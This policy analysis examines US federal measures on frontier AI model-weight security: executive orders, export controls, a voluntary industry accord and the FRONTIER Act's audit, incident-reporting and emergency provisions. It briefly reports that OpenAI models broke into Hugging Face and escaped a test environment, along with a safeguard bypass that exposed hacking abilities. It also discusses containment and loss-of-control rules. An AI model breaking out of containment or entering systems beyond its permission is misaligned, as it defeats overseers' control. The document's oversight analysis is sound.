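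Treating AI as a national secret can keep the public from learning about its dangers. The Schiff–Banks amendment would exempt the notices that companies send to the attorney general from public-records requests. If several companies agreed to hold back a model because it might help someone build a biological weapon, the public might never find out. Keeping the model's technical details secret would be sensible, but the exemption would also cover the companies' reasons for the delay.

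Foreign researchers could bear some of the burden of tighter security. Lohn said China has used rewards and coercion to draw AI experts home, so developers have reason to worry about insiders. But Lohn also said American policies that repelled foreign talent had helped China's recruitment, and recommended more visas and a more welcoming climate. Developers that treated nationality itself as a warning sign could drive away people whose skills would then benefit a competitor.

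Developers of open-weight models have a different concern, which is that a broad definition of an attack could make researchers afraid to use distillation, also a normal way to make smaller, cheaper models. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supported the bill's aim but called for targeted changes so that it would not discourage legitimate research. Lohn observed that the United States had already lost its lead in open models to China. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described legislation in Congress to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones.

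The focus on China can also draw attention away from harms that American companies cause at home. Lohn urged Congress to be cautious about the sacrifices it makes for AI, including in energy, water, privacy and copyright. Johnson noted in the article on Harrigan's bill that the companies accusing Chinese competitors of copying their models face lawsuits from artists and media organizations for allegedly training on their work without permission or payment.

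## What has the executive branch required without a new statute?

Presidents already have some power over AI developers, and if they can use it well, the case for a new security law is weaker. The Biden administration used existing statutes to ask developers how they protected their model weights and to restrict the weights' export. The Trump administration abandoned both measures within four months of taking office. Its own steps, all taken since June 2026, mostly concern who may use a model and how the model behaves.

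### The 2023 reporting duty

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense and collect information from companies. AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI policies, classifies the order as applying mainly to the government, but one section directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The state laws later used the same threshold.

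Companies had to report who owned and held the weights, and which physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. They also had to describe how they protected the training process against sophisticated threats, and to share the results of safety tests.

This required companies to disclose information, as the later state laws do, but the reports went to the federal government instead of the public, so companies had less reason to remove sensitive details. No state law now gives an agency routine access to a developer's full security plan.

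The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey in 2024 and that September proposed a rule to make the reports regular. A company that planned to cross the threshold within six months would have had to notify the department, which would have sent it questions. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The law firm Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* describes the revocation as a sign of a lighter approach to AI regulation.

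The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months, and ending it required only a president's signature. The president's power to collect information under the Defense Production Act did not depend on Biden's order, so a later president could try to impose the duty again.

### Export controls on weights

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended export controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models. Export controls let the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. The rule exempted weights that developers had already published.

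The rule also limited exports of advanced chips to most countries. A cloud company could get broad permission to build data centers abroad if it accepted conditions on cybersecurity, physical security and staff. These included the strictest controls that federal agencies require for unclassified cloud services. The conditions were a binding security standard for those data centers, and a company that failed to meet them risked losing its supply of chips. But a developer that kept its weights in the United States and exported nothing had no security duty under the rule, even though a spy could also steal weights stored domestically.

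Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, calls this a "non-enforcement policy". Formal repeal requires a notice in the Federal Register, but an agency can stop enforcing a rule immediately. The 2024 reporting rule might therefore have gone unenforced even if it had been finished.

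### A voluntary framework

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026, created a voluntary process for reviewing new models. The NSA's director decides which systems are "covered frontier models" using classified tests of hacking ability, rather than the count of computing operations that the state laws use. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

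The order lists protecting American intellectual property from theft among its aims, but its only security conditions on frontier models cover the access that developers give the government. That access must come with suitable protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. These conditions are useful because everyone who gains access to a model is another possible source of leaks, but they do not affect how the developer guards its own copy of the weights.

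The framework might go further, but the administration has kept it confidential. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies urged Trump to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In mid-October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unpublished and that no outsider could be sure which models it covered. Whatever the framework contains, developers can decline to take part, and a president can revoke the order at any time.

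The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer limits only what officials can do under that section and leaves their powers under other laws intact.

### The export-control letter to Anthropic

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers when Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its most advanced models. The order covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in his letter, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so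 it disabled both models for everyone.

The government was worried about misuse of the models, not theft of their weights. Mayer Brown cited reports that an American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards that exposed their hacking abilities. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

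The letter was binding, but its legal basis was doubtful. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department had advised that using software over the internet is not an export, because the user never receives the software. Mayer Brown noted that a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it does not have that power now. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the license requirement applied worldwide.

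The department would have a stronger legal basis for regulating weights, since a company that sends its weights abroad is transferring a file. It could probably use a similar letter to restrict where a developer stores weights or which foreign employees may handle them. But a license governs only the transfers a company chooses to make, not theft. To improve defenses against theft, the department would have to make better security a condition of the license, much as the diffusion rule did for data centers.

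The Commerce Department may have done something like this in June. In a second letter on June 26, Secretary Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for that model. He had reviewed the "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had also promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards", which the letter did not describe. Both models were back in service on July 1.

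In a letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress objected to how little they knew about the decision. They asked whether the department had followed the public notice process that export law sets out for emerging technologies, whether other models had the same abilities, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and what would end the restriction.

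An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's authority. Because access has been restored, the court may never rule on that question. The department could then try the same approach again, and developers would not know whether it was legal.

### The September accord and the December deadlines

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed a two-page accord. It calls for four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

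- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board that oversees all of this.

None of these layers expressly covers the theft of weights, though some controls on AI agents would hinder a thief. The outside check looks stricter than the Illinois compliance audit because the auditor must judge whether the controls work. If a company included weight security among its controls, the check could be a useful test of that security. Amazon and Microsoft, which store other developers' models in their data centers, were not among the six signatories.

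The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it. A company that publicly claimed to honor the accord while ignoring it might be sued for deceiving consumers, but a company that openly withdrew probably would not be.

The administration has since pressed the companies for results. In October its AI task force told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On December 3 the White House announced the first deadlines for the accord, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, listed:

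| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

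The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for their findings. A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor in December, even if the audit were never finished. The White House statement describes controls meant to keep models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The statement sets no minimum level of protection for model weights.

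A security standard could still emerge from this process. The task force's chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The securities industry has such a body, but federal law requires most brokerage firms to join it, and a government agency oversees it. Without similar legal backing, an AI body could not force developers to join it or follow its standards.

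### Do these steps make a statute less necessary?

| Measure | Does it reach the security of weights? | Does it bind developers? | How did it end, or how could it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order and proposed rule | Yes, through reports to the government | The order did; the rule never took effect | Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| AI diffusion rule | Yes, for exported weights and data centers abroad | It would have from May 2025 | The Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it |
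| June 2026 order | Only for access shared with the government | No | A president can revoke it |
| June 2026 letter | Indirectly, by limiting who could have access | Yes, but only Anthropic | The Commerce Department eased it with another letter |
| September 2026 accord | Not expressly | No | Any company can withdraw |

Speed is the best argument for relying on the executive branch. Lutnick's letter took two models off the market almost immediately, and the six companies are due to hire auditors a year before Illinois's audit duty begins. The president also has other powers. The Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI, considers emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and consumer protection law promising, along with the Defense Production Act and export controls. Statutes can also become outdated. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technology had "rendered obsolete" the ideas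 in an earlier report by a House task force on AI, Duball reported.

The administration also prefers cooperation on principle. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

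But the two measures that dealt directly with weight security are the two that the government dropped. An administration can act quickly and flexibly under existing law, but a successor that disagrees can undo its work just as quickly. This matters more for security than for many other policy areas, because guarding against a foreign intelligence service can require years of investment in hardware, buildings and staff. A company has little reason to make that investment to comply with a rule that may be rescinded after the next election.

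A statute would not fully solve this problem. Section 1513 of the defense act depends on rules the Defense Department must write, and a future administration could enforce any statute weakly. But Congress would have to vote to repeal a statute, and courts could order an agency to meet a statutory deadline.

Developers may also have reasons to want a statute. Without one, Anthropic still faced a mandatory order, with no published criteria to follow and no clear way to get its models back. Lawmakers criticized the administration's "ad-hoc" approach in August, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). OpenAI, which signed the voluntary accord, wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that governments should require frontier developers to secure the systems they control.

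## What would the FRONTIER Act require on security?

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would impose security duties on frontier developers whether or not they sell to the government, which no current federal statute does. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill's clause on model weights is nearly the same as California's and lets each developer choose the level of protection. But a new official would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, and licensed assessors would judge whether the largest companies' safeguards are adequate. Either measure could turn a disclosure requirement into a security standard, although gaps in the bill's text weaken both.

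### Three tiers of developer

The duties grow with a company's size. The U.S. House of Representatives text measures size over the preceding 36 months and counts a company together with its affiliates:

| Tier | Size test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None, beyond having started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
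| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | The duties above, plus a published framework, a yearly compliance audit and registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | The duties above, plus an adequacy assessment at least every six months |

A startup that had spent $4 billion but earned $20 million would be in the lowest tier. It would have to report a theft of its weights but would not need a plan to prevent one. A company with $2 billion in revenue and $6 billion in spending would need a plan and an auditor, but nobody would have to judge whether the plan was adequate. About five companies would be in the top tier, according to the Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary that praises much of the bill.

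The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, could raise these thresholds but not lower them. This could become a problem as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, as it did from 2012 to 2023, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about an eighth of that in two years and would be exempt, even if it could help someone build a weapon. The Canary Institute wants Congress to let the Under Secretary lower the computing threshold.

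### Does the bill set a minimum for security, or only for the document?

Section 4(a) requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must include information on how the developer carries out "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". On its own, this clause would demand no more than California's.

Section 3(b) goes further than any state law. It gives the Under Secretary 180 days to issue regulations "establishing minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks". The regulations must address every topic in Section 4(a), including weight security, and the Under Secretary must review them each year.

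On a narrow reading, these minimum requirements would apply only to what the document discusses. The Under Secretary could require companies to describe their access controls and the attackers they expect, but not to strengthen those controls. Section 4's title, "Transparency and reporting", supports this reading, as does the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which calls the rulemaking power "narrow". The bill also reserves adequacy assessments for very large developers, so a smaller company could argue that Congress meant only to check whether companies like it keep their promises.

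The broader reading fits the bill's definitions better. A framework consists of "technical and organizational protocols" to manage and mitigate catastrophic risk, and a minimum requirement for a protocol can easily be a requirement about what people must do. Suppose the Under Secretary required every framework to include a rule that two employees approve any copying of the weights. The requirement would formally apply to the document, but a developer must comply with its own framework, so it would have to adopt the control in practice.

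The sponsors may well have wanted this result. In *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), Trahan's office described a similar power in the June draft of the legislation as allowing "minimum quality standards". But the courts would ultimately decide what the statute allows, and since the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright* they no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The Under Secretary would have a stronger legal case for requiring particular safeguards than for requiring companies to withstand a particular kind of attacker, since the latter looks less like a requirement for a framework.

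Enforcement is a more serious weakness. Section 4(a) lists what a framework must contain but does not mention the regulations, and the penalties in Section 4 apply only to violations of "this section". The sponsors' summary says frameworks must meet the minimum requirements, but the summary is not legally binding. A company with a substandard framework could therefore argue that it had broken only a regulation issued under Section 3 and so owed no penalty. Congress could fix this by adding a few words to Section 4(a).

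### Who would judge whether the security is good enough?

The yearly compliance audit for large developers closely follows the Illinois one, and neither requires the auditor to have expertise in computer security. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, pointed out in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that the FRONTIER Act's auditor would not need a federal license.

Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization". The Future of Privacy Forum described independent verification as a possible middle ground between companies assessing themselves and the government reviewing them directly. It would work as follows:

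1. An organization applies for a license with a plan that sets out its methods, the qualifications of its staff and any subcontractors.
2. The Under Secretary grants the license after finding that the organization is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.
3. A developer chooses a licensed organization and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
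4. The organization reports at least every six months, to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
5. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the organization has another seven to judge whether those fixes are adequate.

The organization could hire specialists, such as a firm that tests defenses by trying to break in. It would have to issue a new report within seven days if it concluded that an earlier favorable finding no longer held.

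The assessors would ask whether a developer's safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Weak security could pass this test. Suppose a model is expected to produce $20 billion in benefits, and poor security leaves a 2 percent chance that terrorists steal it and cause $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, so the model passes. Spending $100 million on better security might cut that chance to 0.5 percent and avoid $1.5 billion in expected damage, but the test would not clearly require it. Developers of more useful models could leave more risk in place.

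The test also omits much of the harm that worries Congress. It does not cover the strategic advantage a foreign state gains by stealing a model, unless that leads to mass casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage. Catastrophic risk includes risk from a developer's "storage" of a model, so it should cover a stolen model that helps kill more than 50 people.

A developer could also reject the assessors' advice. The bill sets penalties for refusing access or failing to respond to a report, but not for failing to make a recommended fix. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill this gap, though the phrase may refer to failings by the assessors rather than the developer. If the rules don't require fixes, the pressure to make them would come mainly from publicity, since the developer must publish a redacted version of each report.

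Assessors would have some reason to be frank. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an assessor's license if a model it verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the assessor had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice. But assessors would be immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes. They would also compete for about five developers, who choose their own assessors, so losing one customer might mean losing a fifth of the market. To monitor this risk, the bill would have the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits for Congress, report every year on whether assessors are independent.

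States are exploring the same idea. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that Virginia enacted a law in 2026 ordering a study of it. California's SB 813, as enacted, requires a state agency to designate such organizations by January 1, 2028, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026).

### Reporting stolen weights

The bill's clearest improvement on state law is its definition of a critical safety incident, which covers any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their unauthorized modification or removal, even if nobody is hurt. A developer that discovered a theft would have 72 hours to tell the Under Secretary, whereas the state laws generally require a report only after death or injury. The federal reporting duty would apply to every frontier developer, including those too small to need a framework.

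The definition covers an employee who opens the weight files without permission, even without copying them. But what counts as unauthorized depends partly on the company's own rules. A developer that let hundreds of engineers read the weights would have worse security than one that allowed only ten, but fewer incidents to report. The definition also omits failed break-ins and thefts of know-how. Senator Gillibrand's bill on military AI would cover attempted thefts, but only for defense contractors.

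The reports might contain little at first. A developer would have to state the incident's date, why it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Under Secretary could require more by regulation but would not have to. The Canary Institute complained that the bill "grants no investigative authority at all", such as the power to subpoena documents, and contrasted this with the powers of plane crash investigators.

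After an incident, the Under Secretary could order a very large developer to undergo an extra assessment, and could then demand the unredacted report and the materials it was based on. The Under Secretary would have no such power over other developers, though the attorney general could obtain documents by suing them.

### What the government would see

Developers could redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or their "risk-prevention mechanisms". The last category is broad enough to cover nearly everything in the security section. But a developer that redacts a document would have to send the Under Secretary a complete copy. No state law gives an agency this routine access. Without it, an official would struggle to write sensible minimum requirements or notice that one company's defenses were much weaker than its competitors'.

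The FRONTIER Act contradicts itself on whether the Under Secretary would receive full compliance audit reports. The general rule on redactions would provide the full report, but the audit clause would provide only a redacted copy, even on request. Findings on the security of model weights are among the most likely to be redacted, so lawmakers would need to resolve the contradiction.

Collecting every leading developer's security plan in one office would also create an attractive target for spies. The bill requires the Under Secretary to restrict access to incident reports, but not to the unredacted frameworks. It exempts the adequacy assessments from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the federal public-records law, but does not explicitly exempt the frameworks or incident reports. FOIA's existing exemption for confidential business information would probably protect most of those documents.

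The bill covers fewer false statements than California's law does. It penalizes developers for false statements in the reports that accompany new models, in their registration filings, and in the reports that very large developers send the Under Secretary after an assessment. Only the post-assessment reports would have to cover weight security. California's ban applies to every large developer's framework and to other public statements about managing catastrophic risk. Under the federal bill, a company that described security controls it did not have could still face a penalty for failing to comply with its framework.

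### How large could the penalties be?

The maximum penalty for breaking the rules on frameworks, audits and incident reports is $1 million per violation, and each day that a violation continues counts as a new one. Take a developer whose framework promises that two employees will approve any copying of the weights:

- The company switches this control off on March 1 and restores it on April 15. It has broken its framework for 45 days, for a maximum of $45 million.
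- On March 10 it learns that an engineer has copied the weights without permission. It must report this by March 13 but waits until April 12. The report is 30 days late, for a maximum of $30 million.

The company could owe up to $75 million. In California, it would not have to report the copying unless someone was hurt, and the broken promise would cost it up to $1 million if a court treated it as a single violation. The Future of Privacy Forum thought the same daily penalty in the June draft might be less strict than state law, because the states do not clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day. That could matter if a company broke many promises at once. But the federal formula looks much tougher on a long lapse in a single control.

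The burden of $75 million would depend on the company's revenue. A developer with $5 billion in revenue over three years takes in $75 million in about 16 days, while for a company just above the $50 million threshold, it would exceed three years' revenue.

The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, which SB 53 does not expressly allow. State attorneys general who chose to receive the incident reports could bring their own cases. The penalty for operating without registering would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's, but the bill would not expressly allow the Under Secretary to refuse to register a company for poor security.

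### Emergency orders

Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and could be renewed only with a new finding. The developer could request a hearing within 10 days, at which the government would have to justify the order. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and deliberate ones could lead to 10 years in prison.

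The secretary could tie a restriction to "specified safeguards or security measures". For example, an order might forbid a company from running a dangerous model until it had moved the weights to isolated servers. This is the bill's most direct way to impose a binding security requirement, but it would apply to one developer at a time and only in an emergency.

The secretary's power to suspend development or use of a model would do little about ordinary security weaknesses. Poor security alone might not make a catastrophe imminent, and by the time the secretary knew that someone planned to misuse a stolen model, it would be too late to protect the weights. An order would bind the developer and anyone knowingly working with the developer, so it would not stop a thief. The power also does not expressly cover storage. If a company had shelved a dangerous model and left the weights poorly guarded,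 it could argue that there was no development or use to suspend.

The secretary might not hear about a danger in time. Verification organizations would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours, but only very large developers would have to retain such an organization. For other developers, the Canary Institute noted, the Under Secretary would receive incident reports but have no duty to pass them on to the secretary.

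Section 8 would also bar any other official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have prevented the June export-control letter to Anthropic, because Secretary Lutnick's stated concern was use by foreign military intelligence. But an administration that wanted to stop a model because it might cause a catastrophe would have to follow the Section 8 procedure, which includes publishing criteria for lifting the order.

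### Start dates and money

The bill has no general effective date, so each duty has its own timetable. Suppose it became law on December 31, 2026:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Emergency powers begin | December 31, 2026 |
| Minimum requirements, licensing rules and the incident-reporting system are due | June 29, 2027 |
| Large developers must have a framework, an auditor and a registration | December 31, 2027 |
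| First report to Congress on incidents is due | January 1, 2028 |
| Very large developers must retain a verification organization | One year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for clients |

If the Under Secretary licensed the first organization in September 2027, developers would have until September 2028 to retain one, and the first assessment might not arrive until early 2029. The bill's limits on state rules for transparency, audits and incident reports would apply immediately.

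These deadlines look ambitious because the bill provides no money. The Under Secretary could charge fees, but only enough to cover the cost of registering developers, not of writing security requirements, licensing assessors or reading incident reports. The Canary Institute described the Under Secretary, whom the secretary would appoint without Senate confirmation or a fixed term, as "an at-will appointee with no budget". Congress could fund the office through a separate spending bill, but without money to hire security engineers, the Under Secretary would struggle to write more than vague requirements in 180 days.

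### What changed from the June draft

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. The sponsors kept the core on frontier models and dropped most of the rest, including sections on jobs and research. The changes affected security in both directions:

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an adequacy assessment? | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Only very large developers |
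| Deadline for reporting stolen weights | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who runs the system? | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with $100 million a year authorized for 2027–2029 | The new Under Secretary, with no money authorized |
| Emergency orders | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Official study of weight protection | Yes | No |

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defined incidents involving weights the same way, so a theft already counted even if no one was injured. But even its lowest tier covered only companies with more than $50 million in annual revenue. A well-funded startup with no sales would not have had to report the theft of its weights, a gap the July bill closes.

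The more important losses concern CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. It would have written voluntary guidelines against model tampering and extraction, and supported standards for data center security. The Under Secretary could have drawn on these when setting minimum requirements.

The draft would also have required the GAO to report on how developers protect their weights and whether those protections are sufficient, according to its *Section-by-Section Summary*. Before Congress settled on a standard, an official study could have tested the claim that developers spend too little on security. But the summary mentions no duty on developers to cooperate, and a study based on volunteers might have missed the worst cases. The GAO report that remains in the July bill covers the market for verification organizations.

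Dropping whistleblower protection weakens the reporting system. Anyone, including an employee, could still confidentially tell the Under Secretary about an unreported theft, but the bill would not protect employees from retaliation by their company.

### The containment proposal

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, wants it to address how developers keep models inside their test environments. At an event in August, Subramanyam said the bill assumed that developers would do "a lot on containment" and proposed adding explicit guidelines, Kelley reported. Subramanyam was still seeking advice on how to write them and had not announced any text.

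A framework does not have to cover containment, so a developer could comply without describing how it isolates a model while testing its hacking skills. The bill makes "loss of control" of a model a reportable incident but does not define the term. The Canary Institute read it as covering any escape from a test environment and asked lawmakers to confirm this. Without a definition, a company could say it never lost control of a model that it managed to shut down.

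A containment rule would also help protect model weights. Both the model being tested and an intruder would find it harder to copy the model's weights out of a test environment that cannot connect to the internet or the company's other systems. Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (2026), sent six days after the bill was introduced, blamed the Hugging Face incident partly on the lack of "legally enforceable standards" for security and containment. The Under Secretary might be able to set such standards under Section 3(b), but they would be easier to defend in court if Congress explicitly called for them.

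### Support, objections and status

The six sponsors, three from each party, emphasized different benefits of the bill in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026). Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, liked that smaller companies would be exempt from most of the rules. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said the OpenAI escape was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Subramanyam called the bill "not perfect" but wanted something that could pass in the current Congress.

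The June draft met resistance from both parties. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Democrats objected to its limits on state law, while Republicans warned that regulation could undermine innovation, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Two technology trade groups had praised the draft for renewing the 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. The July bill omits that renewal, which gives industry one less reason to support the bill.

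The House referred the bill to its energy and commerce and science committees on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September 9, although Subramanyam had pushed for a committee vote that month. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17. LaCasse reported that senators were negotiating a separate safety bill, which people close to the talks considered the only one with a realistic chance of passing before the November elections. If Congress does not enact the FRONTIER Act by January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

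## Which bills would create a federal overseer, and would it oversee security?

The Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act is one of many federal overseers that lawmakers have proposed since 2023. Other proposals would give the job to the Energy Department, the NSA, the Department of Homeland Security or a new independent body. Most would test models' capabilities, but few would check how well developers secure the models. The clearest federal requirement to protect weights was in a December 2024 Senate bill that expired two weeks after its introduction.

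Testing a model is different from inspecting its security. An examiner might test a model's hacking skills by asking it to break into a mock company network and recording how far it gets. An examiner inspecting security would look at who can read the weight files and how the company vets those people, and might hire specialists to try to steal the weights. A model could pass every safety test even if hundreds of employees could copy it from its server. Test results still matter for security because they show how much protection a model needs.

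### From a licensing body to a review office

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a short framework for AI legislation. It called for an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models and audit applicants. Licensees would have needed programs for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting. The framework set no separate condition on securing model weights. It proposed export controls to keep advanced models from China and Russia, but such controls do not prevent theft.

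The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a U.S. Senate bill from Utah Republican Mitt Romney and four colleagues, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear technology or hacking.

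Three clauses dealt with how developers protect their weights:

- **The standard.** The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), working with the NSA and others, would have had to "develop or identify" standards to safeguard "model weights and other sensitive information".
- **The duty.** Developers would have had to implement those standards and report to the office on how they had done so.
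- **The check.** The office's reporting procedures could have included ways to verify that developers had implemented the standards.

Together these provisions amounted to a binding security standard, and the words "other sensitive information" could have extended it to the know-how that state laws leave out. Verification was the weakest part, because the office could have chosen to rely on companies' own reports.

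The office could also have checked security through its reviews. Before releasing a model, a developer would have tested it with an evaluation designed by the office and submitted the results. The office could then have opened a review. It would have had to finish the review within 90 days and make sure that the developer met every requirement of the act, including the security standards.

The office could have blocked a release only if the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. The bill did not define poor security as such a risk, though officials might have argued that it was one because a thief could strip out a stolen model's safeguards. The office could have fined a developer up to $1 million a day for an ordinary violation of the security standards, and the attorney general could have asked a court to order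 compliance.

The text also set no deadline for the security standards, although the office's testing standards were due within a year. It covered only models "accessible to users in the United States", so a company could have argued that a model it kept for its own research was exempt, however valuable its weights.

Romney introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, and it died when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

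### The Energy Department as tester

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which replaced the licensing body they had proposed earlier with a testing program in the Energy Department. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, weights and architecture details. A developer that refused, or that released a model without complying, would owe at least $1 million a day, the amount Romney's bill had set as a maximum.

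The program would look for dangers such as loss of control and foreign adversaries using a model as a weapon. A developer would have to take part before releasing a model, but it appears the model would not have to pass the tests. The department would also develop "containment protocols", which might help keep a model inside its test environment. Biometric Update describes no duty on developers to protect their model weights from theft.

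Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, including possible standards and licensing requirements. If tests suggested that superintelligence was likely to arise, the Energy Department would have to develop options that could include nationalization. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee on September 29, 2025, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists no later action.

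### Review by the NSA

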